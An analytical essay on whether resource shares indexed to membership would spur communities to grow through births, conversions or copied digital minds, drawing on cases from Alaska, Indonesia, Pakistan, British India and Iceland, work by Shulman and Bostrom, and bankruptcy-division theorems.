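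Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly (2024), in *Economic incentives surrounding fertility*, compared Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states that stands in for Alaska without the dividend. Between 1982 and 1988, Alaska had on average 11.3 more births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 than this mix, an increase of 13.1%. The increase came from women over 20 and was largest, at 16.9%, among those aged 35 to 44. Alaska's oil economy also went through a boom and a bust in those years, and the mix of other states may not account for this.

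In *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, Cowan and Douds found that larger payments raised fertility one and two years later, particularly among disadvantaged people. They estimated that replacing two minimum payments with two average ones would raise the yearly rate from 80.03 to 86.53 births per 1,000 women, or about 8%. The effect was largest for first births.

Some of these births may only have come earlier. Luo and Zhou (2026), in *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*, used survey data from 1976 to 2025 to separate the timing of births from the number of children women have over their lives. They found that the dividend led women to have children younger, which raises the birth rate in a given year even if no woman has more children.

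An indexed share depends on when members have children as well as how many they have. Suppose two communities of equal size both have three children per couple, but one has a new generation every 25 years and the other every 30. After 150 years the faster community has had six generations and the slower one five, so the newest generation is 1.5 times as large in the faster community. A community that knows the next reference date could also encourage its members to have their children before then.

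The dividend has not kept Alaska's births up in the long run. According to Alaska Economic Trends (2026), the state had fewer than 9,000 births in 2025 for the first time since 1978, and the total was 21% lower than a decade earlier. The studies are fairly good evidence that parents respond to money they receive themselves, but they give no reason to expect the same response to a payment that goes to a community of thousands or millions.

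### Group norms and birth rates

Bezin, Chabé-Ferret and de la Croix (2025), in *Strategic Fertility, Education Choices, and Conflicts in Deeply Divided Societies*, modelled the difference between parents who decide alone and groups that set norms. In their model, two groups compete for wealth that has no secure owner. If only numbers count, group a's power to claim it is N_a/(N_a + N_b), the formula for an indexed share. In other versions, education also adds to a group's power.

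A group's size affects how many children its members have when each group sets a norm to benefit its typical household, but not when parents decide for themselves. Under such norms, if education and numbers count equally, members of smaller groups have more children and educate them more.

The model is less like the contest above than it first appears, because each group divides what it wins equally among its members. This is per-head use, and it gives a group that sets a norm some reason to keep births down. Small groups have the least reason to do so, because outsiders bear most of the dilution. Pooling communities would also gain more from each birth if they were small, though their gain would be a larger total. A finding that small groups have more children would therefore fit either account.

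Bezin and colleagues tested their predictions using data on 3.19 million women aged 45 to 59 from Indonesian censuses between 1971 and 2010. They compared women by the size of their religious group within their regency, a district of local government. Women in the second-lowest tenth of group sizes had about 4 surviving children, compared with 3.6 for women in groups of median size. The pattern held after they allowed for schooling, child mortality, marriage, religion and living in a town, and when they left out migrants.

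Women in the smallest groups had fewer children, about as many as women in large majorities. The model can produce this too, if education counts for more than numbers. Tiny groups then spend so much on schooling that each additional child becomes expensive.

The difference of 0.4 children is large, but women weren't randomly assigned to small or large groups, as the researchers acknowledge, and small groups may differ from large ones in ways the censuses don't record. The timing also makes the strategic explanation less convincing. Indonesia gave its regencies much more money and authority in 2001, when the women in the 2010 census sample were already between about 36 and 50. Most of the births in the data therefore happened before then, when religious groups had much less to gain from controlling a regency.

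There is also evidence that people encourage large families for reasons other than increasing their group's share. Bezin and colleagues cite a report that some local religious leaders do so because they think small families and formal schooling threaten the group's traditions. At weddings among the Toba Batak, a mostly Christian people of Sumatra, guests recite a poem that wishes the couple 17 sons and 16 daughters. The recorded explanation is that families with many sons can expand and defend their own property. If so, the family itself benefits, and no norm is needed to align its interests with the group's.

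Results from other countries are mixed. Small groups have more children in Malaysia and China. However, China's one-child policy restricted the Han majority and exempted ethnic minorities, which could explain the difference there without any strategy by the minorities. In Thailand, fertility hardly varies with group size. Of the four African countries examined, only Senegal shows a similar pattern.

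Israelis and Palestinians are probably the best-known example of a supposed contest through births. Fargues (2000), in *Protracted National Conflict and Fertility Change*, links their relatively high and irregular birth rates in the twentieth century to the conflict and the migration it caused. Birth rates differed among Jewish immigrants from many countries but converged as they gradually formed one society. Palestinians started out as one society, and their birth rates diverged.

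Later birth rates only partly fit the idea of a contest through births. *The Politics of Demography in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* reports 3.1 births per woman among both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel, after a rise among Jews and a marked fall among Arabs. The rate among Palestinians in the occupied territories was 4.1, down from 5.9 less than 20 years earlier. A contest could explain the rise among Jews, but not why the other two rates fell while the conflict continued. Competition for seats in Israel's parliament doesn't explain the pattern either, since birth rates were higher among Palestinians in the occupied territories, who don't vote for the parliament, than among Arab citizens, who do.

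Both peoples have more children than related populations elsewhere. According to UnHerd, Jewish women have an average of 3.17 children in Israel and 1.5 in the United States and Britain. Arab women have 3.49 in the Palestinian territories and 2.69 in Jordan. Differences in religious observance and family benefits could explain much of these gaps. The demographer Anaïs Simard-Gendron, whose research compares Israeli and Palestinian birth rates going back to 1995, said that the conflict influences births on both sides in The CJN's article *Quebec demographer surprised by Mideast conflict’s effect on fertility*.

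But couples in a war may want more children because they fear losing some, or may put off having any, without considering their people's share of the population. *Intensity of conflict and fertility in the occupied Palestinian territory* (Cetorelli and Khawaja, 2017) compares the number of Palestinians killed each year between 1993 and 2009 with women's birth histories. This comparison can show whether births change with violence, but not which of these motives explains the change.

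Bezin and colleagues conclude that groups would have no need to compete through children if institutions secured everybody's property. A deal among value communities with indexed shares would differ from all of these cases, because secure institutions would encourage such competition by guaranteeing a larger share to any community that grew. Leaders could tell their members exactly how much each birth would add to the community's share, which nobody in an Indonesian regency could have known.

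### Pakistan's revenue formula

Pakistan comes closer to having a written formula that rewards population. The National Finance Commission, a body of the central and provincial governments, periodically agrees on an "award" that divides tax revenue between the centre and the four provinces. Population used to be the only criterion for the division among provinces. According to Dawn's *Preserving the essence of NFC*, the 2010 award weights population at 82%, poverty at 10.3%, revenue at 5% and low population density at 2.7%. A province's share is thus mostly indexed, and the population part is 0.82 × n_i/N.

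Several ministers blame the formula for encouraging population growth, or at least for failing to discourage it. The planning minister, Ahsan Iqbal, says that provinces have no effective incentive to slow their growth and that those that slow it should get more money (Geo News, *Minister raises concerns over NFC formula, says federation facing financial constraints*, 2026). He has also proposed gradually reducing the weight given to population. The finance minister, Muhammad Aurangzeb, said in June 2026 that the population formula "has to be reviewed and has to change" (Geo News, *Population growth*, 2026), and in July he again signalled a review (Bilal, *Finance Minister Hints at Review of NFC Award's Population-Based Formula*, 2026). The United Nations Population Fund wants the formula to reward "balanced population outcomes" rather than size (Dawn, *Pakistan to enter 2026 as fifth-most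 populous country*, 2025).

These arguments are based on the formula's weights, not on data about births. A provincial government that receives money for each resident also has to provide that resident with schools and clinics, so it may gain little from growth. Even if it gains, couples decide how many children to have, as in any other community. The most plausible way the formula could affect births is by leading the government to neglect family planning. But Pakistan has other reasons for high fertility. Only 46.5% of women can read, and women with no education have more than four children on average, according to the same Geo News article on population growth.

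The shares have also not followed births since 2010. The award set each province's share in law as a percentage, with 51.74% for Punjab, the largest province, and 9.09% for Balochistan, the least populous. By July 2026 the governments had not agreed on a new award, so the old percentages still applied. The commission formed in August 2025 to negotiate one had put off its first meeting until December. A child born in 2012 has therefore not yet brought any province more money under the formula. Provincial leaders may expect a later census to count eventually, but that depends on a negotiation with no firm date, so the incentive is much weaker than one would expect from the 82%.

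Pakistan Today's *Mustafa Kamal criticises NFC award formula* (2026) reports that Kamal, the health minister, objects that the NFC formula disadvantages smaller provinces such as Balochistan. The World Bank wants to replace population as the main criterion with a measure of each province's spending needs and capacity to raise revenue. Gulf News' *World Bank urges Pakistan to revamp NFC Award formula* gives fiscal reasons for this, such as the federal deficit and weak tax collection. Either argument could justify a change even if the formula has no effect on births.

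The government has also set a target of halving population growth to 1.25% by 2035, and Pakistan Today's *Pakistan Population Growth* (2026), an editorial, questions whether changes to the award would help reach it. A new award could provide some evidence if it gave population less weight and the shares actually followed later censuses. The change would affect every province at once, the same problem that makes India's freeze hard to study, but it wouldn't affect them equally. Punjab has a little over half of Pakistan's population and Balochistan about 6%, so under the population part of the formula an extra resident is worth about twice as much to Balochistan as to Punjab. If the formula encourages births, a lower weight should slow growth more in Balochistan.

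## Indexed shares and conversion drives

A community with an indexed share can raise that share by recruiting adults, without waiting for children to grow up. An adult who leaves a rival to join the community raises its share by more than a birth does.

### What a convert is worth

Suppose communities A and B have N members between them, and A's share is s. A birth in A adds one to A's membership and one to the total, so A's share rises by (1 − s)/(N + 1), or about (1 − s)/N. A convert from B adds one to A's membership and leaves the total unchanged, so A's share rises by 1/N. A convert therefore raises A's share by about as much as 1/(1 − s) births, which is two births if A has half the members and ten if it has nine tenths.

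The difference comes from dilution. A birth adds to the total count, which dilutes A's own members too, especially if A is large. A convert who was already counted dilutes nobody. A convert from outside the count, such as someone who belonged to no community in the deal, adds to the total as a baby does and so is worth only one birth.

The table gives the results for 100 members and 1,000 units.

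| A's members | Units A gains from a birth or an outside recruit | Units A gains from a convert from B | Births equal to one convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.91 | 10 | about 1.1 |
| 50 | 4.95 | 10 | about 2 |
| 90 | 0.99 | 10 | about 10 |

Large communities gain little from births, but a convert is worth 10 units to a community of any size. Keeping a member who would otherwise join the other community is worth the same. Large communities have few people left to convert and many members to lose. If A has 90 of the 100 members and a tenth of each community wants to switch, A loses nine members and gains one. Doubling its recruitment would gain A one more member, while persuading a third of the leavers to stay would keep three. Small communities will probably put more effort into recruiting, and large ones into retention.

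When there are more than two communities, a birth in A slightly reduces every other community's share, but a conversion reduces only the share of the community that lost the member. If someone moves from C to A, B's share stays the same. C has a much clearer grievance than it would after a birth, and it knows whom to blame.

This assumes that communities pool their shares. If they divide them per head, a conversion under indexing leaves everyone's portion at 10 units, so members who care only about their own portion have no reason to seek or prevent it. Fixed shares can give individuals a reason to switch. If A and B each hold 500 units and A has shrunk to 25 members while B still has 50, a member of B could nearly double their portion by professing A's values. A's existing members would each receive less, so they would have good reason to question the newcomer's sincerity. A community that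 pools an indexed share has reason not to question it, since it gains from a convert whether or not the convert is sincere.

### Reasons, payments, pressure and obstacles to leaving

A can win members by giving people reasons to accept its values, paying them to join, or threatening those who refuse. It can also make it harder for members to leave. Each method raises A's share in the same way, but only giving reasons suggests that the new share reflects the values people hold after hearing the arguments and thinking them over. Someone who is paid to join may also be sincere, but the payment makes it hard to tell, even when the registration is genuine.

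In the example above, each convert brings in 10 units a year for A, so A can pay a convert up to that much without a loss. B can respond by paying its own members to stay. If everyone were willing to move for the best offer, the bids would rise to 10 units, turning pooled use into per-head use and leaving neither community anything for its common aims. This is less wasteful than a contest through births, since people receive the payments and can use them as they like. But a community that wanted to leave its galaxies untouched would have to give them away to keep its members. Communities whose members have firm convictions could pay less.

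Pressure over religious membership is common even where no share depends on membership. *Brothers sentenced to four years in prison, fined and exiled*, an account from Article 18, a group that campaigns for Christians in Iran, reports that a court sentenced two converts for "deviant propaganda". It adds that the authorities routinely press converts to recant. If Iran's religious communities held indexed shares, every forced recantation would count the same as a sincere one.

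Obstacles to leaving are harder to judge, because a community may have its own reasons for them. Norway pays registered religious communities a grant for each member. The state refused funding to the Jehovah's Witnesses, and later their registration, partly because members shun people who leave. The Supreme Court of Norway's *Decisions to deny Jehovah’s Witnesses state funding and registration were invalid* (2026) summarises the judgment, which overturned the refusals by three votes to two. The majority held that shunning didn't put undue pressure on members, since it is part of the community's doctrine, people know about it when they join, and it doesn't apply to relatives in the same household. The dissenting justices stressed that people who leave may lose contact with family members, and that the rule is meant to have tangible consequences for them.

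The majority's standard may be right for religious freedom but too weak for counting members. A state can reasonably tolerate shunning while doubting that everyone who stays under the threat of it shares the community's values. Parties to a deal with indexed shares would have to decide how much of this pressure to tolerate when a community's income depends on how many members it has.

### Shares that follow changed minds

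The best argument for indexing is that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Suppose 40 of B's 50 members come to think, after long reflection, that A was right. Under fixed shares, A's 90 members still have 500 units and B's remaining 10 have the other 500, so half of the resources serve values that nine tenths of the people do not hold. Under indexing, A would receive 900 units. This is a serious objection to fixed shares in a deal that lasts for centuries, because people may learn a great deal in that time about what is worth wanting.

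Allegiances can shift substantially in a short time, as they have in Iceland, which pays religious bodies a sum for each member. According to Statistics Iceland's *Religious and life stance affiliation 1 January 2015*, the national Lutheran church's share of the population fell from 85.4% in 2005 to 73.8% in 2015. By 2026 it was 56.3%. If Iceland had divided a fund according to fixed 2005 shares, the church would now have about four and a half times as much per member as everybody else.

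Much of this change, however, didn't come from people changing their minds. The church had only about 8,000 fewer members in 2015 than in 2005, while the population had grown by more than 35,000. Even if its membership had stayed the same, its share would have fallen to 76.2%. Some of the fall came from immigrants and from children whom nobody registered with the church. An index reflects all of these changes as well as any changes of mind.

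The usual objection to indexing is that it is meant to reward persuasion but encourages communities to buy converts instead. Suppose that winning a convert by argument costs community A 12 units, paying someone to join costs 6, and each convert brings in 10. Without the reward, A has no financial reason to do either. The reward makes payment profitable but not argument, so A shifts its effort to payment. If the shares are paid out every year, one payment of 6 units could bring in 10 units a year for as long as the convert stays, and A could spend the surplus on more converts. The first community to pay for converts would have an advantage until its rivals did the same.

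The reward could also make honest arguments less persuasive, because listeners who know that a preacher's community gains 10 units from each convert have reason to discount what the preacher says, even if it is true. Communities might also soften their values to attract more people. A movement to keep galaxies untouched could admit members who want to settle a few of them, then members who want to settle more, and end up with a large share but little of its original purpose.

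This reply is strong, but a freeze wouldn't necessarily make persuasion honest. People also spread their values because they believe in them, and governments and churches have used force without any formula to reward it. Fixed shares remove only one bad motive, and they also remove a good one, because a community that keeps its share when members leave has less reason to answer its critics. The choice therefore depends largely on how much of the movement between communities would result from reasoned persuasion, and on whether the parties could prevent the rest. If they could ban payments for converting and make it easy to leave, the case for indexing would be much stronger.

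### Shuddhi and tabligh in British India

British India is the best-known case in which religious communities competed for converts while the government counted their members. Dayananda Saraswati founded the Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, in 1875. It adapted a purification ritual called shuddhi to bring people into Hinduism, especially those whose families had become Muslim or Christian. Its most famous campaign began in 1923 among the Malkana Rajputs, who lived around Agra and were nominally Muslim but kept many Hindu customs. The organisers, led by Swami Shraddhananda, claimed tens of thousands of converts.

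Muslim organisations sent their own preachers to the same villages to teach and win back nominal Muslims, work known as tabligh. A few years later, Muhammad Ilyas started the Tablighi Jamaat, a movement to strengthen Muslim practice, among the Meos south of Delhi, who also had mixed customs. Riots between Hindus and Muslims became more frequent during the 1920s, and in 1926 a Muslim man shot Shraddhananda dead.

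The British had been taking a census every ten years since the early 1870s, and in 1909 they gave Muslims separate electorates, in which only Muslims voted for certain seats. According to *The Inner Revolution* (Mehta 2020), an essay in an undergraduate history journal, the British assigned places on local councils by each religion's proportion in the census, which "sparked an intense competition for access to political power". That would make the councils an early example of indexed shares. But competition for power can take many forms, so it doesn't follow that the seats caused the conversions.

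The order of events suggests that religious motives came first. *Arya Dharm* (Jones 1976), a history of Hindu movements in the Punjab from the 1860s to the First World War, starts with reformers who adapted their traditions to British rule. They developed new ideologies and a stronger group identity, and an openly Hindu politics grew out of these. The Arya Samaj was also using shuddhi decades before the separate electorates of 1909. In Gujarat, the Samaj attracted a large following around 1900 because people feared that Christian missionaries were gaining converts after a famine. Christians made up only about 1% of India's population, so they hardly threatened Hindu seats.

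The seat rules of the 1920s further weaken the link between indexed shares and conversion drives. In 1916 the Indian National Congress and the Muslim League had agreed on a fixed percentage of seats for Muslims in each province, and the British largely adopted these figures. In the United Provinces, which included Agra, Muslims were about a seventh of the population and had 30% of the elected Indian seats. Converting the Malkanas therefore wouldn't have changed the number of Muslim seats. Leaders on both sides could still expect future negotiators to consider the census, much as Pakistan's provinces may expect a later count to matter.

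The leaders' public statements don't settle the question, because British officials suspected after 1907 that the Arya Samaj was a political organisation, which gave its leaders good reason to describe shuddhi as purely religious. The census probably intensified the rivalry by giving each community a number it could watch rise or fall, but it didn't start the rivalry, and nobody can tell from this record how many conversions it caused. Historians might learn more by comparing the British provinces with the princely states, most of which had no elected seats to divide. The Tablighi Jamaat has since spread to many countries that don't divide seats by religion, so its missionary work doesn't depend on such a division.

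The case also differs from a deal among value communities because families and villages often changed religion together. A Malkana who took part in shuddhi may have been following relatives or village elders. Conversion also affected whom people could marry and eat with, so a change of registration is weaker evidence of a person's values than it would be in a community defined only by its members' beliefs.

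### Iceland's Zuists

In Iceland the link between recruitment and money is much clearer. Part of every taxpayer's income tax is a "parish fee", which the government passes on to the religious or secular body they belong to. The 2016 budget set the fee at about US$80 per taxpayer for the year, and more than 40 bodies besides the national church qualified for it, according to The Guardian. If someone belongs to no registered body, the state keeps the money (National Secular Society, *Icelanders turn to the ancient faith of Zuism to escape religion tax*, 2015).

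Zuism, which claims to continue the religion of ancient Sumer, gained official registration in Iceland in 2013 and had four members at the start of 2015. Later that year, activists took it over and promised to refund the fee to anyone over 16 who joined, as Iceland Monitor's *Icelanders flocking to the Zuist religion* (2015) reported. More than 3,100 people, almost 1% of the population, had signed up by early December. The Guardian reported that this took two weeks, while Roads & Kingdoms' *The Beautiful Joke of Zuism* reports that more than 3,000 joined in two days. To grow as much through births, a community would have needed about three quarters of all the children born in the country in a year.

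The Zuists offered each recruit the whole sum that the recruit would bring in, which is the most a community can offer without a loss. But many people evidently joined as a protest. The organisation's stated aim, quoted by the International Business Times UK, was to get the government to repeal laws that favour religious bodies and abolish its register of citizens' religions. One of the group's elders told Roads & Kingdoms that the fee was like an "atheist tax". Joining was the only way to get it back, so some people may have cared more about the principle than the $80. Nobody knows how many would have joined an ordinary religion for the same money.

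It is also unclear how many recruits came from other religious bodies. Iceland Monitor's *Over 3000 Icelanders turn to Zuist religion* (2016) cites the national registry in reporting that 3,176 people left the national church for Zuism in 2015. About that many people joined Zuism in total, and other accounts say most of them had already left Christianity. The newspaper may have assumed that every recruit came from the national church. At the start of 2015, about 41,700 Icelanders had no religious affiliation or belonged to no registered body, so the Zuists could have found all their recruits without drawing members from other religious bodies.

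Iceland pays religious bodies a set sum per member instead of dividing a fixed stock among them. The Zuists therefore received the same fee for a recruit from outside the registered bodies as for a convert from the national church, and the state bore the cost of the outsider's fee. Under an indexed share of a fixed stock, the outsider would have reduced the amount paid per member and brought in less than a convert. Iceland's rule gives religious bodies more reason to recruit outsiders than an indexed share would.

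Other groups grew without offering a refund. According to Fortune (2015), the Zuists had more members in December 2015 than Ásatrúarfélagið, a society that revives the old Norse religion. Ten years later, Ásatrúarfélagið had 6,250 members. The state's payments also went to the groups these people joined, in line with the argument for indexing.

Politicians who supported the national church complained that people were joining the Zuists to save tax, and called on the state to deregister the group. A Zuist spokesperson answered that nobody can measure the sincerity of a belief. The tax authorities didn't forbid the offer, but they warned that they would tax any refunds as income, which reduced its value. Iceland examines organisations before it pays them, but it has no similar test for their members. The US State Department's *2023 Report on International Religious Freedom* describes a four-member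 panel, nominated by the University of Iceland, that reviews each organisation's application for registration.

After a legal fight over the leadership, two of the founders, the brothers Ágúst Arnar and Einar Ágústsson, regained control of the organisation in 2017. Prosecutors charged them in 2020 with fraud over its money. A court acquitted them in 2022, but they were later convicted, and in March 2025 a final ruling upheld their prison sentences. Zuism lost its registration the same year. The case concerned the brothers' handling of the organisation and its income, and the authorities prosecuted nobody for joining in return for a refund.

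## Copying digital minds to gain weight

To grow through births or conversion, a community needs many people to cooperate. Couples have to want children, the children have to keep their parents' values, and even the Zuists had to persuade more than 3,000 people to sign up. The owner of a digital mind would need only hardware to copy it. If copies count as members, each one raises an indexed share as much as a birth does. No society has faced this yet, so the evidence consists of models and arguments about minds that may never exist.

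### Speed, cost and control

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how quickly a population of digital minds could grow. Anyone can copy software exactly, and building more hardware is profitable as long as the minds running on it earn more than it costs. Population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A community that started with one digital mind and doubled in size every month would have more than 8 billion in under three years. A human population growing by 2% a year would need over 1,100 years for the same 33 doublings.

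Shulman and Bostrom also expect a digital mind to cost far less than a human brain and body at the same standard of living. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says they give little evidence for this beyond the falling price of hardware. That objection is fair, and the hardware for a humanlike mind might stay expensive for a long time. But in a division of galaxies, copying is still worthwhile as long as each copy uses fewer resources than it brings in.

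Copying also makes it possible for one person to pay for new members and collect most of the community's gain. Someone who owns both the hardware and a large part of what the community receives can do this with a million copies, without needing any couple to agree to have children.

The owner can also choose the copies' values in advance. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) points out that copying an AI whose goals don't refer to itself produces a population with identical motives. The owner could test one mind carefully and then duplicate it, which neither parents nor missionaries can do. A designer could also make minds that need very little for themselves and care only about the community's total. Communities that grow by copying would therefore probably pool their shares, which they must do to gain from growth under indexing.

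Fast copying also makes fast deletion likely. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace "obsolete" minds with newer ones, leaving many minds with short lives. An indexed share could add to that pressure. If the parties count members on a known date, a community could run a billion copies that day and delete them the next. The other communities would lose resources to members who no longer existed, and if the copies had interests of their own, a billion of them would have died to increase their community's share.

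### A contest with unequal costs

The earlier model of the contest for members assumed that every community pays the same for a new member. Suppose instead that A adds copies at c₁ units each, B adds members at c₂ units each, and the two divide a stock of V units. With n₁ and n₂ new members and N = n₁ + n₂, one more member brings A about V n₂/N² units and brings B about V n₁/N². Each community stops adding members when this gain has fallen to its own cost:

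V n₂/N² = c₁ and V n₁/N² = c₂.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives n₁/n₂ = c₂/c₁, so A's share is

s₁ = c₂/(c₁ + c₂).

Adding the two equations gives N = V/(c₁ + c₂). Each community then spends the same amount, V c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)², however much their costs differ.

For example, suppose the stock is 10,000 units, and adding a member uses 1 unit for A and 99 for B. A adds 99 copies and B adds one member, so each uses 99 units. A receives 9,900 units and has 9,801 left. B receives 100 and has 1 left. If B added a second member, it would receive about 98 more units but use another 99.

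| Cost of B's members, as a multiple of A's | A's share | Spent by both together | Left to A | Left to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 9 | 90% | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 99 | 99% | 1.98% | 98.01% | 0.01% |

Waste is therefore a poor measure of the damage the contest does. Between equals, half of the stock is wasted and the shares don't change. When A's members cost one ninety-ninth as much as B's, only about 2% is wasted, but nearly all the rest goes to A, and B ends up with 1/2,500 of what it would have had in a contest between equals.

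The waste returns once a second community can make copies using few units. If C also needs only 1 unit per copy, A and C each add 2,500 copies and together use up half of the stock. A first member would now bring B about 2 units but take 99 to add, so B adds no members and receives nothing.

These effects are smaller but run in the same direction when the communities already have members. Suppose A and B start with 50 members each and divide 1,000 units, and A uses 0.1 units to make a copy while B uses 9.9 to add a member. B gains nothing by growing, since its first new member would bring in only about 5 units. A grows to about 657 members and receives 93% of the stock, after using only about 6% of it to make copies. B still has 50 members, but each one's share falls from 10 units to about 1.4.

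### Basic incomes and voting clones

Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to institutions that already treat people equally per head. Many people have proposed a universal basic income, an equal payment to everybody, in case AI causes mass unemployment. If digital minds have as strong a claim to the payment as humans do, and their number grows quickly, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spent the money where it does the most good, most of it would go to digital minds with low living costs. They compare giving a digital mind a year of life with giving a human a day.

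The Effective Altruism Forum post objects that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people who need more, and few regard this as discrimination against everyone else, so a state could pay humans more than digital minds. This is a good answer to the problem of equal payments, but it only delays the point at which copying exhausts the fund. If a fund of 1,000 units supports 100 humans who need 5 units each and copies that need 0.05 each, equal payments fall below 5 units after the hundredth copy. If the state pays by need, it can support all the humans and at most 10,000 copies. If the number of copies doubles every month, it grows from 100 to 10,000 in less than seven months.

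Voting raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. By ordinary democratic principles, digital minds that made up an enormous majority would be entitled to political control, including control over transfer payments and property law. A community with a fixed share of the galaxies might therefore lose it if the parties had a common body that allocated votes by membership and could rewrite property law.

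The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of "ems", human minds emulated in software, which people copy as they need them. *Ideas wanted*, a post on LessWrong, asks what would become of one person, one vote in such a world. A commenter there argued that giving every running copy a vote would severely restrict legal copying, and feared a huge majority of copies without votes. Bostrom and Shulman write that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

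### Bonds, quotas and shared votes

To find out which restrictions might be acceptable, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely limit reproduction, because a few irresponsible people could bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if a restriction would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce this quickly, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds that can.

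An agreement could require parents to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs before creating it. This would protect a basic income fund, since each new mind would arrive with its own support, but it would do little to protect shares of votes or galaxies. A mind that needs 1 unit to live on might bring its community 100, so the community would still gain by creating it. A larger charge could remove A's cost advantage. In the example with 10,000 units, a charge of 98 units per copy would bring the shares back to half each, but the two communities would again spend half of the stock on growth. If A had to pay its charges into the common stock, the parties would at least recover that amount.

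Another possibility is to limit how many members each community may add. A quota proportional to current membership would keep the shares constant, making an indexed share equivalent to a fixed one, while an equal quota for every community would let small communities catch up with large ones. Agreeing on the quota would therefore be about as hard as agreeing on the shares. A quota would also require inspections. Bostrom and Shulman think that society would need to be able to govern activity on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report any crime and discard the rest of the inspector's memories. This would protect privacy, but inspectors would still need access to every computer in every galaxy covered by the deal.

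Their remaining suggestion would let people make copies but require them to share their own voting power with those copies. Someone who made nine copies would have a tenth of a vote, as would each copy. This is a fixed share applied to one person, and whoever does the copying dilutes their own vote.

A more general version of the idea covers moral weight as well as votes. Each person would receive one unit of both, once, around the time of birth, and copying could never create more. Identical twins would get a unit each, because two children are born. A person who moved from a brain to a computer would keep their unit. If the original survived, the two would share that unit and have to agree on how to use it.

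Newly designed minds are harder to handle than copies. If each one received a full unit, an owner would design a million of them instead of making duplicates, or alter each duplicate slightly and call it new. The proposal would therefore give a new mind a unit only if making it is about as slow, expensive and unpredictable as raising a child. That would stop the contest for weight, but it would also leave many minds with no weight at all because they were made efficiently.

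Sharing a unit also brings back the problem of exclusion. If ten copies divide one unit and nine are deleted, the survivor has the whole unit. A copy could therefore gain from deleting the others, much as tribe members who divide casino profits can gain when other members are disenrolled. A deal could cancel a deleted copy's weight instead of returning it to the others, but then rivals outside the group would have a small reason to want copies deleted.

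### Splitting one claim

Economists who study bankruptcy have worked out exactly when dividing a claim among several claimants gains nothing. A bankrupt firm leaves E units to creditors whose claims total Q, which is more than E. Under the proportional rule, a creditor with a claim of q receives qE/Q.

*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) uses an example in which three creditors claim 1, 3 and 3 from a firm worth 6. Under the constrained equal awards rule, everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim, so the creditors get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor invents a partner and splits the claim of 3 into two claims of 1.5, the payments become 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The second creditor and the partner together get 3 instead of 2.5. Under the proportional rule, the second creditor's total is 18/7,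 or about 2.57, with or without the partner.

Ju and colleagues prove that the proportional rule is the only one with this protection, under the following conditions:

- No two claimants can change their total by merging their claims, and nobody can change theirs by splitting a claim in two.
- The payments use up the whole stock.
- For at least one claimant, payments don't run off without limit in both directions when claims move between claimants. A rule that never pays a negative amount meets this condition.
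- There are at least three potential claimants, and each has only one type of claim.
- The rule covers every way of distributing the same total of claims among any group of claimants.

O'Neill had proved an earlier version with more conditions, and Chun and de Frutos showed that some of these were unnecessary.

The core of the proof treats the payment on a claim of q as a function w(q), with E and Q held constant. If splitting a claim doesn't change the total payment on it, then w(x + y) = w(x) + w(y) for any two claims x and y. The only functions that satisfy this and stay within bounds have the form w(q) = kq. Because the payments add up to the whole stock, E, k must be E/Q.

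If a deal needed protection only against splitting, rules other than proportional division would also work. *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems* describes families of rules that resist splitting or merging alone, and Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar, in *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules*, use such conditions to characterise constrained equal awards and its counterpart, constrained equal losses. Under equal losses, every claimant gives up the same amount, as far as their claim allows. With claims of 1, 3 and 3 and a stock of 6, each claimant gives up a third of a unit, so the second gets 2.67. Splitting that claim in half would reduce the total to 2.5, so the rule penalises copying. But it rewards merging, since the two large claimants would get 5.5 with a single claim and only 5.33 with two. Digital minds might be able to merge as easily as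 they copy, so a deal among them needs protection against both, and only proportional division provides it.

The theorem holds total claims constant. Suppose A and B have 50 members each, every member has a claim of 1, and they divide 1,000 units in proportion to claims. One member of A makes nine copies. If the ten of them divide the original claim, each has a claim of 0.1, A's claims still add up to 50, and A still receives 500 units. If each copy brings a new claim of 1, A has 59 of 109 claims and receives about 541 units. The division is proportional in both cases, and an indexed share is the proportional rule with a claim of 1 for every member. So copying increases a community's share only if the copies bring new claims. Whether they should depends on what the parties think newcomers are owed, which no formula for dividing the stock can settle. Claimants can also split a claim among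 people who don't exist, which is a problem for whoever counts the members.

### When copies become different people

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any such rule against two principles that Bostrom had set out earlier with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both concern moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of, such as neurons or silicon. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same standard to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

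Vote-sharing satisfies both principles fairly easily on the day of copying. Ten exact duplicates would vote the same way, so giving each a full vote would count one person's opinions ten times. The rule would also apply to a duplicated human, so it doesn't discriminate by substrate, although in practice nearly all the burden would fall on digital minds.

Fifty years later, the case for splitting one vote among the ten is much weaker. They have had different jobs and friends and now disagree about politics. They shared a vote because they were in effect one voter, and they no longer are. Yet each still has a tenth of a vote, while a neighbour with a very similar mind has a whole one because the neighbour was never copied. The remaining difference between them and the neighbour is how they came into existence, which the ontogeny principle treats as irrelevant to moral status.

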